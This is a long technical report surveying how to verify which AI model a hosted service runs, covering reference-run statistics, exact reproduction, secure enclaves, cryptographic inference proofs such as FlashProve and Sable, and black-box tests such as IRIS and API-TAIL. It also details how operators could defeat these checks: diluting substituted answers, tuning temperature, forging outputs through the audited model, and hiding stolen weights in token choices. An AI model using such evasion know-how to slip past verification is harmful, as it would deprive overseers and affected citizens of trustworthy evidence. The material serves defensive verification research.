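The audited model should have written "refused", so if the log contains "approved", the gap is 2.6 − 2.3 = 0.3. When Karvonen and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B honestly on different machines, only one or two tokens in 1,000 had a gap above 0.15. One such gap proves nothing, but an honest server shouldn't produce many. Their method, Token-DiFR, caps very large gaps and averages the rest over many tokens.

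The verifier can check a logged answer without generating it again, by feeding the prompt and the answer into the model together. This produces the scores for every position in one pass, which often processes three to five times as many tokens per second as normal generation. Because the model scores each position using the logged text before it, a harmless mismatch at one position doesn't affect the rest of the comparison.

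In most honest runs, over 98% of the tokens matched exactly. A copy of the model quantized to 4 bits still matched on 92% to 93%, so the test needs many tokens to tell the two apart.

### What the detection figures mean

Karvonen and colleagues report their results as AUC, the area under the curve of detection rate against false alarm rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen batch of tokens from a server with a quantized model gets a higher score than one from an honest server. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

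An AUC of 0.999 can still hide a problem, because it averages over strict and lenient alarm thresholds, and a verifier who accuses a government needs a strict one. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also computed the figure using only thresholds with fewer than 1% false alarms. For 4-bit quantization of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of their three models, they found:

| Tokens in the batch | AUC | AUC with false alarms below 1% |
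|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.978 | 0.792 |
| 300 | 0.999 | 0.977 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A thousand tokens is three or four of the ministry's answers, so a verifier could expose wholesale quantization within minutes. The method also detected a quantized model disguised by adjusting its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The same adjustment defeated a simpler test that measured only how likely the model was to produce the text.

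Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the honest servers could use either of two GPU types, the test missed a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 in Qwen3-30B-A3B even with 10,000 tokens. A few thousand tokens were enough to detect it when both sides used the same hardware. Karvonen and colleagues also left one honest program out of their main baseline for this model because its rounding differed from the reference about as much as a mild form of quantization did. The ministry's manifest should therefore specify the GPU type and the software. Otherwise, the verifier will have to tolerate differences large enough to hide such changes. The largest model in these tests had 30 billion weights, while the ministry's has 200 billion.

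In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on five companies that served Llama 3.1 8B to the public. They switched off random sampling, so they didn't need a seed. One company's answers were consistent with the 8-bit format it advertised. Two others diverged more from the reference, and both were using an older chat template with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. So reference runs can reveal a changed prompt as well as changed weights. But a dishonest company could reserve the right model for requests that switch off random sampling, so the ministry's ordinary answers need seeds.

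### Fingerprints of the model's inner state

Tokens reveal little about the computation behind them, since a quantized model picks the same token most of the time. Karvonen and colleagues' other method, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes on the way to each token. There are thousands per token, too many to send, so the operator multiplies them by a random matrix that it shares with the verifier and sends the few numbers that result:

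fingerprint = P × activations

The verifier recomputes the fingerprint with the audited weights and measures its distance from the original. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantization with an AUC of 0.9997, or 0.985 when counting only false-alarm rates below 1%. With four tokens, both figures rounded to 1.

Fingerprints work well against an operator who wants to save money, because computing the right fingerprints means running the right model. They're much weaker against the minister. An official could write a refusal by hand, feed it through the audited model and send the resulting fingerprints, which would match. The match shows only that the audited model processed the text, and the verifier needs the seed to check whether the model also generated it.

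### How much room is left

Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who controls an inference server and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary answers for an accomplice posing as a user to collect. The attacker can send information only by choosing among tokens that the verifier would accept. If the verifier would accept any of four tokens at some point in an answer, the attacker's choice conveys log₂ 4 = 2 bits, but it conveys nothing if only one token is acceptable.

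For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they estimate that their check limits the hidden information to under 0.5% of what the attacker could otherwise send, with fewer than 1% false alarms. A theft that would take a day without the check would take more than 200 days with it. The 0.5% figure is an upper limit whatever method the attacker uses, but it assumes that the log, the random draw and the verifying server are all beyond the attacker's reach.

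The same leftover freedom matters at the ministry. In Rinberg and colleagues' experiments, rounding left more than one acceptable next token at about 2% of positions. A 300-token answer would have about six such positions. If each had two acceptable tokens, roughly 2⁶ = 64 different answers could pass. An operator with enough time could generate all 64 and send the one it preferred.

### Reproducing the arithmetic exactly

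Exact reproduction would close that gap. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, argues that most of the apparent randomness comes from incomplete records. Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ran models repeatedly on NVIDIA GPUs with ordinary software and got identical results, down to the last bit, after fixing these conditions:

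- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the format the server uses
- the way the server divides the model among its GPUs
- the software versions
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

Only the last of these varies from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per step. The content of the other requests made no difference in these tests, except in some models with integer weights, where the software combined parallel sums in whatever order they arrived. Using another version of the same routine removed the problem in the case Cankaya traced.

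A verifier with the same type of GPU can then demand an exact match. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so a verifier wouldn't need any GPU. In one test on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the program reproduced all 71 million intermediate values in the attention layer, which relates each token to earlier ones. It failed to match the H100 on some very short texts, for which NVIDIA's software switched to a proprietary routine. Cankaya hasn't extended the program to mixture-of-experts models, which include most of the largest models, though repeated runs of several such models on real GPUs did match each other.

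Exact matching can also expose unreported requests. If the ministry slipped one into a batch, the batch would be larger than the log showed, and the rounding in the other answers would usually change. But some batch sizes produce the same rounding, and newer software can make results independent of batch size. Such software makes answers easier to reproduce but removes this clue.

Even if the model's scores match bit for bit, the seed still has to be checked. Otherwise the official with the handwritten refusal could pass this test too.

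### Anthropic's prototype

AI companies are starting to use such checks on themselves. In an October 19, 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic said it had built a prototype that runs on its production inference and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began signing all its internal token traffic, which caught one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it considers the old name, "provable inference", too narrow for the several ways it sees to achieve high assurance.

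This suggests that the engineering is feasible at a large company's scale, but the update gives no method, sampling rate or error rate. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote both *DiFR* and the study of weight theft, so the prototype may use similar ideas. Because Anthropic is checking its own servers, the checks can protect the company from a rogue engineer but give a customer or a government no independent evidence about Anthropic.

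### How many answers to check

Suppose the ministry gives a million answers a day, m of them from an unaudited model, and the verifier reruns a random share s of the total. Each substituted answer escapes the sample with probability 1 − s, so the chance that all of them escape is about

(1 − s)^m.

For a 95% chance of catching at least one, the verifier has to reduce this to 0.05, which gives

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/m).

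| Substituted answers per day | Answers to check | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 | 0.003% |
| 1,000 | about 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 100 | about 30,000 | 3% |
| 10 | about 259,000 | 26% |
| 1 | 950,000 | 95% |

A few dozen reruns a day should therefore catch a cost-cutting company, but an engineer who alters ten decisions will probably escape detection unless the verifier reruns a quarter of the ministry's decisions.

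If a letter, its prompt and the answer total 1,000 tokens, a model with 200 billion weights needs about 400 trillion arithmetic operations to process them. Cankaya's estimates of processor speed and the extra work of imitating a GPU imply that 3,000 such checks a day would occupy at least nine large server processors, and 259,000 would occupy about 740. Verifiers with GPUs would need far fewer machines.

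The table also assumes that a reference run detects every substituted answer and never flags an honest one. A statistical test with a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 30 false alarms in 3,000 checks, each needing investigation. Averaging over the whole sample avoids this problem when most answers come from the wrong model, but the average hardly changes if only one answer in 1,000 does. Exact reproduction is most valuable against rare substitutions because even a single mismatch is evidence of one.

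A verifier becomes more likely to catch a persistent adversary over time. If an engineer alters ten answers every day and the verifier checks a random 0.3% of each day's answers, then after 100 days the engineer will have altered 1,000 answers and the verifier will have a 95% chance of having caught at least one. But most of the 1,000 citizens affected will have received altered answers that nobody checked. The verifier could also choose some answers to check, such as rejected claims from one district, or let anyone who appeals a decision request a reference run of their own case, whether or not it was in the random sample.

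### Who may hold the weights and the letters

Someone other than the ministry has to run the audited weights. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, points out that customers without reference weights can only compare a closed model's answers with its earlier ones. This comparison may reveal a change, but it doesn't show whether the original model was the audited version.

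The developer already has the weights and could do the reruns, but it may hesitate to accuse a paying customer, and it would see citizens' letters about their income and health. The ombudsman's office has less reason to ignore a mismatch, but the developer may not want to give it the weights, which are the developer's most valuable file.

As a compromise, the developer could send the encrypted weights to a TEE on the ombudsman's premises. Someone who breaks this TEE could steal the weights, but the ministry still can't forge the comparison, because the machine isn't in its building. Rinberg and colleagues suggest that the verifying server could also stay disconnected from networks most of the time, since it doesn't have to respond quickly.

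*IMMACULATE* (2026) tests a version of this, with the reference run inside an Intel TEE. Its experiments cover heavy quantization and swaps to much smaller models, such as replacing a 70-billion-weight model with an 8-billion-weight one. The reference run stores each weight in 32 bits, so the ministry's model would take up 800 GB of protected memory.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) reduces the memory needed by checking part of the model at a time. The operator records and hashes the activations that enter and leave each block of layers, and the customer recomputes selected blocks inside a TEE. This adds 14% to 83% to the operator's work, according to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces*. Checking one block can also miss a change in another.

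The log creates its own risk, because a minister could use a complete record of citizens' questions to sort them by political views. The gateway can reduce this risk by storing only the seed and a salted hash of each letter and answer, while the ministry keeps the text it already has. After the draw, the ministry hands over the sampled texts, and the verifier checks them against the hashes. If the ministry claims to have lost a text, the verifier should count it as a failed check. Otherwise, the ministry could hide texts that don't match by claiming to have lost them.

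## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced an answer

An inference proof removes the need, present in a reference run, for someone other than the ministry to hold the weights. The ministry computes the proof on its own machines, and a parliamentary committee can check it on an ordinary computer without ever seeing the model. The proof relies on mathematics, so the committee doesn't have to trust whoever owns the building or made the chips.

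### What a proof claims

The ministry first publishes a commitment to the weights. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, then writes the claim behind each answer as

y = F(W, x, r)

where W is the committed weights, x the input, r a random seed that the server didn't choose, and y the answer. F is the exact computation that turns the first three into the fourth. The input includes the system prompt, so the verifier has to take the prompt from the manifest, as in a reference run.

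Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists four properties such a proof should have. An honest provider's proof passes, nobody can forge a proof of a false claim, the proof reveals nothing beyond the claim, and checking it takes much less work than the original computation. The third property, called zero knowledge, matters to a developer whose weights are a trade secret, because without it each proof gives away a little information about the weights.

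### Checking a multiplication at a random point

Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the ministry's server multiplies a matrix A of activations by a matrix B of weights and reports the result C. With a semicolon between the rows:

A = (1, 2; 3, 4)

B = (5, 6; 7, 8)

C = (19, 22; 43, 50)

A verifier can check the multiplication with less computation than repeating it would take. It picks two random numbers, say u = 2 and v = 3. It combines two rows by multiplying the first by 1 − u = −1 and the second by u = 2, then adding the results. It combines two columns in the same way, using 1 − v = −2 and v = 3.

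1. Combine the rows of C: −1 × (19, 22) + 2 × (43, 50) = (67, 78).
2. Combine the two numbers that result: −2 × 67 + 3 × 78 = 100.
3. Combine the rows of A: −1 × (1, 2) + 2 × (3, 4) = (5, 6).
4. Combine the columns of B: −2 × (5, 7) + 3 × (6, 8) = (8, 10).
5. Multiply the results of steps 3 and 4 and add: 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

Steps 2 and 5 agree. If the server had reported 51 instead of 50, step 2 would have given 106. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, the full multiplication takes a billion small multiplications, while this check takes about three million.

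The server has to fix C before it learns u and v. Otherwise, it could add 3 to the 43 and 2 to the 50, and the two errors would cancel out.

Proof systems do this arithmetic with whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime p, as hours do on a clock. A wrong 2 × 2 result then passes with probability at most 2/p. Sable, Solberg's proof system, uses a prime a little over two billion, which would make that probability about one in a billion. Sable reduces it further by picking its random points from a much larger set.

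### The sumcheck protocol

The committee has neither A nor B, so it can't carry out steps 3 to 5. The sumcheck protocol, which dates from 1992, lets the ministry prove the total to it anyway. In the example the ministry has to show that 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100. It writes both products as values of a single formula,

g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k),

which gives the first product when k = 0 and the second when k = 1. Then:

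1. The ministry sends the formula multiplied out: g(k) = 40 + 18k + 2k².
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
3. The verifier picks a random k, say 4, and computes g(4) = 144.
4. The ministry now has to show only that 5 + k is 9 and 8 + 2k is 16 at that point, since 9 × 16 = 144.

If the total were false, the ministry would have to send an incorrect formula to pass step 2. That formula would agree with the correct one for at most two values of k, so with a random k the ministry would almost certainly have another false claim to defend.

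A real model adds up thousands of products at a time. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of 1,024 products takes ten rounds. The last round leaves one claim about the activations and one about the weights. The 9 comes from activations that the previous layer computed, so the ministry proves it with another sumcheck on that layer. The ministry continues backward through the model in this way until it reaches the citizen's letter, which the verifier has.

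For steps in a model that aren't sums of products, such as exponentials, the proof system uses a table of all permitted pairs of input and output, and the ministry proves that every pair it used is in the table. The system also has to prove that no number grew large enough to wrap around, because otherwise a cheat could pass off a false equation that holds only because of the wrapping. In Sable, adding up 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach a quarter of the prime at which numbers wrap around. Solberg counts about 700 billion table lookups for one text of 16,384 tokens in a model with 32 billion weights.

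In practice, the ministry derives the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so nobody else has to be there to pick them. Anyone checking the proof can repeat those hashes, even years later.

### Where the commitment to the weights comes in

The verifier checks the 16, which is a claim about the weights, against the published commitment. With a plain hash of the weight file, the verifier would need the whole file to compare, so Sable and FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, instead expand the weights with an error-correcting code and build a Merkle tree over the result. In Sable's code, two different sets of weights differ in at least half of the encoded values. Checking about a hundred random positions is therefore enough to expose a change to one block, which a plain sample of 459 blocks from the ministry's file would almost always miss. The ministry also has to prove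 that the committed values are a valid encoding and that the encoded weights give 16 at the chosen point.

The root of this tree is different from the hash in the manifest, so someone has to check that both come from the same weights. For Sable, anyone who has the weights can recompute the root. FlashProve mixes secret random numbers into its commitment to hide the weights, so an auditor would need both the weights and those numbers, or would have to watch the ministry compute the commitment. The auditor can then sign the commitment and put it in the transparency log. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, warns customers not to accept the commitment from the service they are checking. If the ministry could supply its own commitment, it could commit to a different model and still produce a valid proof for every answer.

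The 16 also illustrates why zero knowledge is necessary. It is the result of one equation with the four weights as unknowns:

6 × 5 − 9 × 6 − 8 × 7 + 12 × 8 = 16.

A verifier who collects four different equations of this kind can solve them for all four weights. Large models leak weights more slowly, but Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of Sable's proofs would reveal the weights. A zero-knowledge system adds random numbers to what it sends, so the equations no longer determine any of the weights.

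### FlashProve

Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues wrote in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that the best ones were still thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. At a workshop summarized in *AViD Workshop 2026*, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how several groups had been closing the gap over two years.

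Anthropic released FlashProve on November 2, 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* gives the same date, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026) dates the company's blog post to November 3. Anthropic built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, and published the code for anyone to use. FlashProve is separate from the prototype on Anthropic's production servers that the company reported in October. According to Ticong, Anthropic has announced no plans to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

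The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion weights, in a version that a third party had quantized to 4 bits. The model is a mixture of experts and uses only about 17 billion of its weights for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main figures:

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Computing the commitment | about 39 minutes |
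| Size of the commitment | 6.5 MB |
| Proving speed on one H100 | about 110 tokens a second |
| Size of a proof for a 1,024-token request | about 19 MB |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| GPU time, compared with ordinary prompt processing | about 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |

At that speed, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours for the same number of tokens on the same model, according to Anthropic's report, as cited by Infobae. A company called Attestable says it proves at least 53 tokens a second on a different model. The company labels these results as alpha, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, and hasn't published its code.

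One commitment lasts for a limited number of proofs, because each proof opens some of the encoded values and the random numbers can hide only so many. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, consistent with the press figure of roughly 16 million. After that, the provider needs another 39 minutes to make a new commitment.

By default, a proof covers only one token, the one that the model ranks highest given the preceding text. This would be a serious gap at the ministry, because the official with the handwritten refusal could let the model add the last word and then prove only that word. Another setting checks every token of a reply, and Anthropic found that this made no measurable difference to speed, but it applies a looser rule than requiring each token to be the model's first choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling.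 The ministry could also cut off the paragraph that tells a citizen how to appeal, because, as Solberg notes, a reply that the provider has cut short still passes.

The security claims also depend on the protocol being the same in the paper, in the team's Lean code (Lean is a program that checks mathematical proofs) and in the software that people run. Anthropic doesn't promise that it is. The team used Lean to prove that the protocol accepts honest proofs, rejects false claims and hides the weights, but someone still has to read the Lean statements by hand to check whether they express what the paper describes.

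Of the two programs that check proofs, the slower is written in Lean, and the team proved that it accepts only what the protocol allows. The faster one, written in C++, has no such guarantee, though it gave the same results as the Lean checker in every test. A court could use the Lean checker in a dispute. The program that creates the proofs has no formal guarantee either. A mistake in it couldn't make a correct checker accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights. Anthropic also warns that the time a proof takes might reveal something about the weights, a problem it left for later. An independent review seems even more necessary because, as ENTER.CO reports, Anthropic credits its own model Claude with the improvements that made the system fast.

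### The proof covers an integer version of the model

A proof of this kind needs whole numbers and an exact rule for every rounding. Commercial services run models with floating-point numbers, which are rounded decimals, and the results can depend on the GPU and the batch. FlashProve therefore proves the computation of a separate, integer version of the model, which doesn't always choose the same words as the original.

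Anthropic compared each token in 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the integer model's first choice. According to Ticong, none of the replies matched in full. The comparison used only scores, without the cryptography. The mismatches don't suggest that anyone had substituted a model, but a strict check would have rejected all of these honest replies.

The result is what one would expect from the rate of small disagreements. On two sets of text from Wikipedia, the integer model's first choice differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions, according to Solberg. If the lower rate applied independently to every token of a 300-token answer, the chance of a complete match would be

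0.932^300,

or less than one in a billion.

The most direct remedy is to serve the integer model. The auditor examines that version and the ministry runs it, so the proof covers exactly what citizens receive. Solberg took this approach and measured its effect on quality and speed. His integer version of Qwen2.5-32B was 8.3% worse than the 16-bit original on perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text. Two newer models lost at most 1.7 percentage points on a test of knowledge and a test of mathematics. When answering one request at a time, his integer software was as fast as standard 8-bit software. With 32 requests at once, it generated text at 79% of the standard speed and took 2.7 times as long to process the prompts. These losses are tolerable for a ministry that can order what it wants, but may not be for a company that competes on speed and quality.

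The provider could also keep the floating-point model and ask the verifier to tolerate small deviations, as FlashProve's looser rule does. Ticong cautions that a reply within the limits can still have come from another source. Limits loose enough to accept honest replies can also let dishonest ones pass. At a disagreement rate of 6.8%, a 300-token answer has about 20 positions where the verifier must accept either of two tokens, so about 2²⁰, or a million, versions could pass. The comparable number was 64 in the reference runs that Rinberg and colleagues studied.

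Song, an independent researcher, proposes in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) to prove pieces of the floating-point computation itself. The provider runs its software unchanged and records the intermediate results. After the answer is finished, the provider commits to these records, and the hash of the commitment determines a random selection of blocks of the computation to check. For each block, the provider proves that the recorded output follows from the recorded input, within that block's rounding error. Errors don't add up from layer to layer because every check starts from the provider's own recorded numbers.

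Song also argues against strict proofs of integer models. If a provider can't prove some of its honest replies, an outsider who sends many requests and notes which proofs fail will learn something about the hidden activations, so the failures break zero knowledge.

At the default threshold of 50%, a provider can skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. If it skips or replaces more than that, each random check has at least a 50% chance of detecting it. Song uses 105 checks in each of three groups, so the probability that one attempt passes a group is at most 2^−105. Even with 2^64 attempts, the provider's chance of passing would be only about 2^−41. Lowering the threshold to 10% takes 2,073 checks in total instead of 315, and the proof then needs 6.6 times the resources.

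Song designed this to guard against providers who want to save money, and it would do so reasonably well. He explicitly excludes small changes to the text, which would include changing "approved" to "refused" on a benefit claim.

*FlashProve-Next* is an unreviewed preprint by a single author, Song, who is not part of the FlashProve team despite the similar name. Its tests found no false rejections in more than 3.8 million pieces of honest computation. But the main proof covers a model with only 0.6 billion weights and took 450 seconds of GPU time, and Song says the fastest version has not yet been proved to be zero-knowledge.

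### Sable, DeepProve and spot checks

Sable gives the most complete guarantee of these systems. A proof covers every token of the reply, the point where it stops, and the random choices. The client picks a number that partly determines the seed for those choices, and at the ministry the ombudsman's gateway could pick it. Solberg, who works for MoonMath.ai, proved 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for about 6.4 cents. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as his own software takes to compute the same tokens.

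But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg considers 19,000 of them enough to reveal the weights, and the ministry would reach that number within a week if it published 3,000 a day. He therefore recommends Sable for models whose weights are public anyway. An auditor with enough GPUs could instead do a reference run of such a model at a small fraction of the cost, so Sable is mainly useful to verifiers without GPUs, or when a court may want to check the evidence years later.

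*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs that cover whole replies. It saves work by proving that the finished text is correct instead of proving each step that produced it. The system handles GPT-2 at 174 tokens a minute and Gemma 3 at 86, but both are far smaller than the ministry's model. A 300-token answer from Gemma 3 would take three and a half minutes to prove and a few seconds to check. Spreading the work over several machines raised the speed to 1,855 tokens a minute.

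Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, give up exactness to save time. The server puts all the activations for an answer into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. The verifier then follows one random path through the model:

1. It picks a random number in the model's output.
2. The server reveals that number and the activations that feed into it, each with its path in the Merkle tree.
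3. The verifier recomputes the number from those activations and the committed weights.
4. It picks one of those activations at random and repeats the check, until it reaches the input.

Checking isolated numbers would work badly because the differences between two models appear mostly in the late layers. The verifier instead follows a path, which ties the output to an input that the server can't change. The server needs only milliseconds, while full proofs take minutes.

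In tests on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check caught every model that behaved very differently, and several attempts to forge the activations failed. Anchuri and colleagues claim no more than that. A copy of the ministry's model that behaved differently only for applicants from one district might be similar enough to pass. The check also reveals some of the weights.

| | What a valid proof covers | Largest model tested | Proving cost | Hides the weights |
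|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | One token, or all tokens by a looser rule | 400 billion weights | 110 tokens a second | Yes |
| Sable | The whole reply, including random choices | 32 billion weights | 44 tokens a second | No |
| DeepProve | The whole reply | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | Yes |
| Spot check | That no very different model answered | 7 billion weights | Milliseconds per answer | No |

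The speeds come from different GPUs and models, so they allow only a rough comparison.

### What proofs would cost the ministry

The ministry wouldn't have to prove every answer. As with reference runs, a random sample would do: 0.3% of the day's answers if the verifier wants to expose 1,000 substitutions, or 26% for ten. Using FlashProve's overhead of 72 to 94 times, the extra GPU time, as a multiple of what the ministry already spends on processing prompts, is:

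| Share of answers proved | Proofs a day | Extra GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3,000 | 0.22 to 0.28 times |
| 26% | about 259,000 | 19 to 24 times |

The smaller sample adds roughly 22% to 28% to the GPU time spent processing prompts, and a smaller percentage to total GPU time, which also includes generating the answers. At 1,000 tokens per request, a single H100 could produce the smaller sample's 3,000 proofs in under eight hours. The larger sample would need about 27 H100s running continuously. The verifier would receive 56 GB of proofs a day for the smaller sample and almost 5 TB a day for the larger one. It could check the smaller sample's daily proofs in about 45 minutes on 24 threads, with one proof per thread. One commitment would last 15 years with the smaller sample and about two months with the larger one.

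All these figures are extrapolated from one benchmark, which Anthropic ran on its own system with one model. FlashProve works only for mixture-of-experts models. If the ministry's model used all 200 billion weights for every token, the ministry would need a different system, and with the same amount of computation per weight used, proving would take about twelve times as many GPUs. The benchmark's requests were also limited to 1,024 tokens, less than two pages of text, so a benefit claim with a medical report attached wouldn't fit.

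## Testing a service from outside, without its cooperation

A journalist who suspects that the ministry has swapped its model has no seeds, attestation reports or proofs, and can only send the service questions and read the answers. A customer of a hosting company is in the same position, and so is a court until it orders an inspection of the machines.

A seeded rerun can check each logged answer, but an outsider can only test whether the service's answers as a whole follow the same distribution as the audited model's. The test is whether P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x), and it covers only the questions x that the outsider thinks to ask.

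### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect answers to the same questions from the service and from a trusted copy of the model. They count the positions at which two answers have the same token and use this as a measure of similarity. From these counts they compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets.

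If the same model wrote both sets, two answers from different sets should be about as similar as two from the same set, and the MMD should be close to zero. Suppose one question gets these two-word answers:

| Trusted copy | Service |
|---|---|
| claim approved | claim refused |
| claim approved | claim refused |
| claim refused | request refused |

1. The three pairs within the trusted copy's answers share 2, 1 and 1 words, or 4/3 on average.
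2. The three pairs within the service's answers also share 4/3 on average.
3. The nine pairs between the two sets share 9 words in total, or 1 on average.
4. The MMD is 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 1 = 2/3.

The tester checks whether 2/3 is large by shuffling the answers between the two sets and recomputing. There are ten ways to divide these six answers into two groups of three, and four of them give 2/3. Chance alone could easily produce this result, so these six answers don't show that the models differ.

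The false alarm rate is the probability that the test flags a service running the audited model. The tester chooses this rate in advance. It is often 5%, which means raising an alarm only if the MMD is higher than in 95% of the shuffles. Power is the probability that the test flags a service running a different model, and it grows with the size of the difference and the number of answers.

With 25 questions, ten answers to each and a 5% false alarm rate, Gao and colleagues' test had a median power of 77.4% against models that had been quantized or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their choice of words). They also fine-tuned a model on computer code and detected the change more than half the time from its continuations of Wikipedia articles, which suggests that an engineer can't count on a narrow change showing only in narrow circumstances.

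### How cheating providers get past the test

Cai and colleagues got much worse results in 2025. Their text classifiers did no better than chance at detecting quantized copies, although the same method is about 98% accurate at telling different models apart. The MMD test detected quantization of their smaller models less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models until the researchers mixed in answers from the original model. When only 20% of the answers came from the quantized copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag one that used only the original model.

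Asking a model to identify itself is even less reliable. The models that Cai and colleagues questioned could usually name their family and developer, but they answered direct questions about their size or number format correctly less than 5% of the time. A one-line system prompt telling the models they were Meta's Llama also made many of them give the wrong name.

Some services return each token's probability with the answer, and these probabilities reveal more about the model's weights than the text does. But the provider can stop supplying them at any time, and four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed in March 2025 didn't supply them at all.

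### Asking for random numbers

Language models are bad at making random choices. When asked for a random digit, one model might favor 7 and another 4. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) describes a test called IRIS that uses these biases. The tester asks the advertised model and some likely substitutes for random digits or strings, then trains a classifier on features of the answers, such as how often each symbol appears. An answer counts as a "tell" if it looks sufficiently unlike the advertised model's typical answers.

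The genuine model produces some tells too, so IRIS estimates the share of substituted answers as

(f − a) / (q − a),

where f is the share of tells from the service, a the share from the genuine model and q the share from the substitute. If the genuine model produces tells 2% of the time, the substitute 62% and the service 20%, the substitute is writing 0.18 / 0.60 = 30% of the answers.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin tried this on mixtures of real answers from 17 commercial models. With 80 questions and 30% of the answers substituted, IRIS detected the substitution 85% of the time on average, with 1.7% false alarms. These figures cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs of models. The other 54 were too hard, either because the advertised model's random strings weren't distinctive or because the models were close relatives, as they probably would be if a provider cheated carefully.

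IRIS also distinguishes a swapped model from changed settings. Its estimate of the share of substituted answers was 4% when the researchers changed only the temperature and 53% when they swapped the model. This avoids accusing a provider over a harmless adjustment. But the ministry's manifest fixes the temperature, so a pass from IRIS doesn't show that the ministry is still running the audited version.

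### Allowing for settings the tester doesn't know

Hosting companies choose their own temperature, penalties for repeating words and system prompts, and often don't publish them. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test for a provider that cheats on only some requests while using unknown but legitimate settings. The tester needs the weights of the advertised model and does the following:

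1. Feed each of the service's answers through the advertised model and compute how surprising the text is to it, compared with text it would typically write itself. The result, z, is in standard deviations.
2. Find the one temperature at which the z values of all the answers together center on zero, and use it for every answer.
3. Count the answers that still have a z above 3.
4. Flag the service if the count is higher than the advertised model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate combinations of settings.

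Step 2 works because a changed setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model produces individual answers that remain surprising at any temperature. In the main experiments, the service failed the test if the number of overly surprising answers out of 200 exceeded a limit, which ranged from five to eight depending on the model and the type of request.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 services that appeared to be running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it honestly. None had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. They then mixed in real answers from other models. For Qwen3.8-27B, with 200 ordinary requests and answers of up to 400 tokens, the test's power was:

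| Substitute | 5% substituted | 10% substituted | 25% substituted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| Previous release, hosted by another company | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Previous release, hosted by its developer | 0% | 0% | 7% |

The last two rows are for the same model, Qwen3.6-27B, so the way a company hosts a substitute can determine whether anyone detects it. Even with 400 requests, the test could still barely detect the version hosted by the developer.

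Under the same rules for avoiding false alarms, the MMD test never detected 10% substitution in the short-answer experiments. API-TAIL is clearly an improvement, and an audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a GPU. But services running the models at 4 bits almost always passed API-TAIL on short answers, so it is a poor test for quantization. API-TAIL also flagged a service that openly adds its own system prompt in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. A tester who knew the ministry's approved prompt could include it in the legitimate settings, and might then detect a different prompt.

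### A secret pattern in the reasoning summary

Some services show users a summary of the model's reasoning alongside the answer. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes SumMark, a method that hides a mark in that summary. SumMark needs the provider's help at the start but not during later tests.

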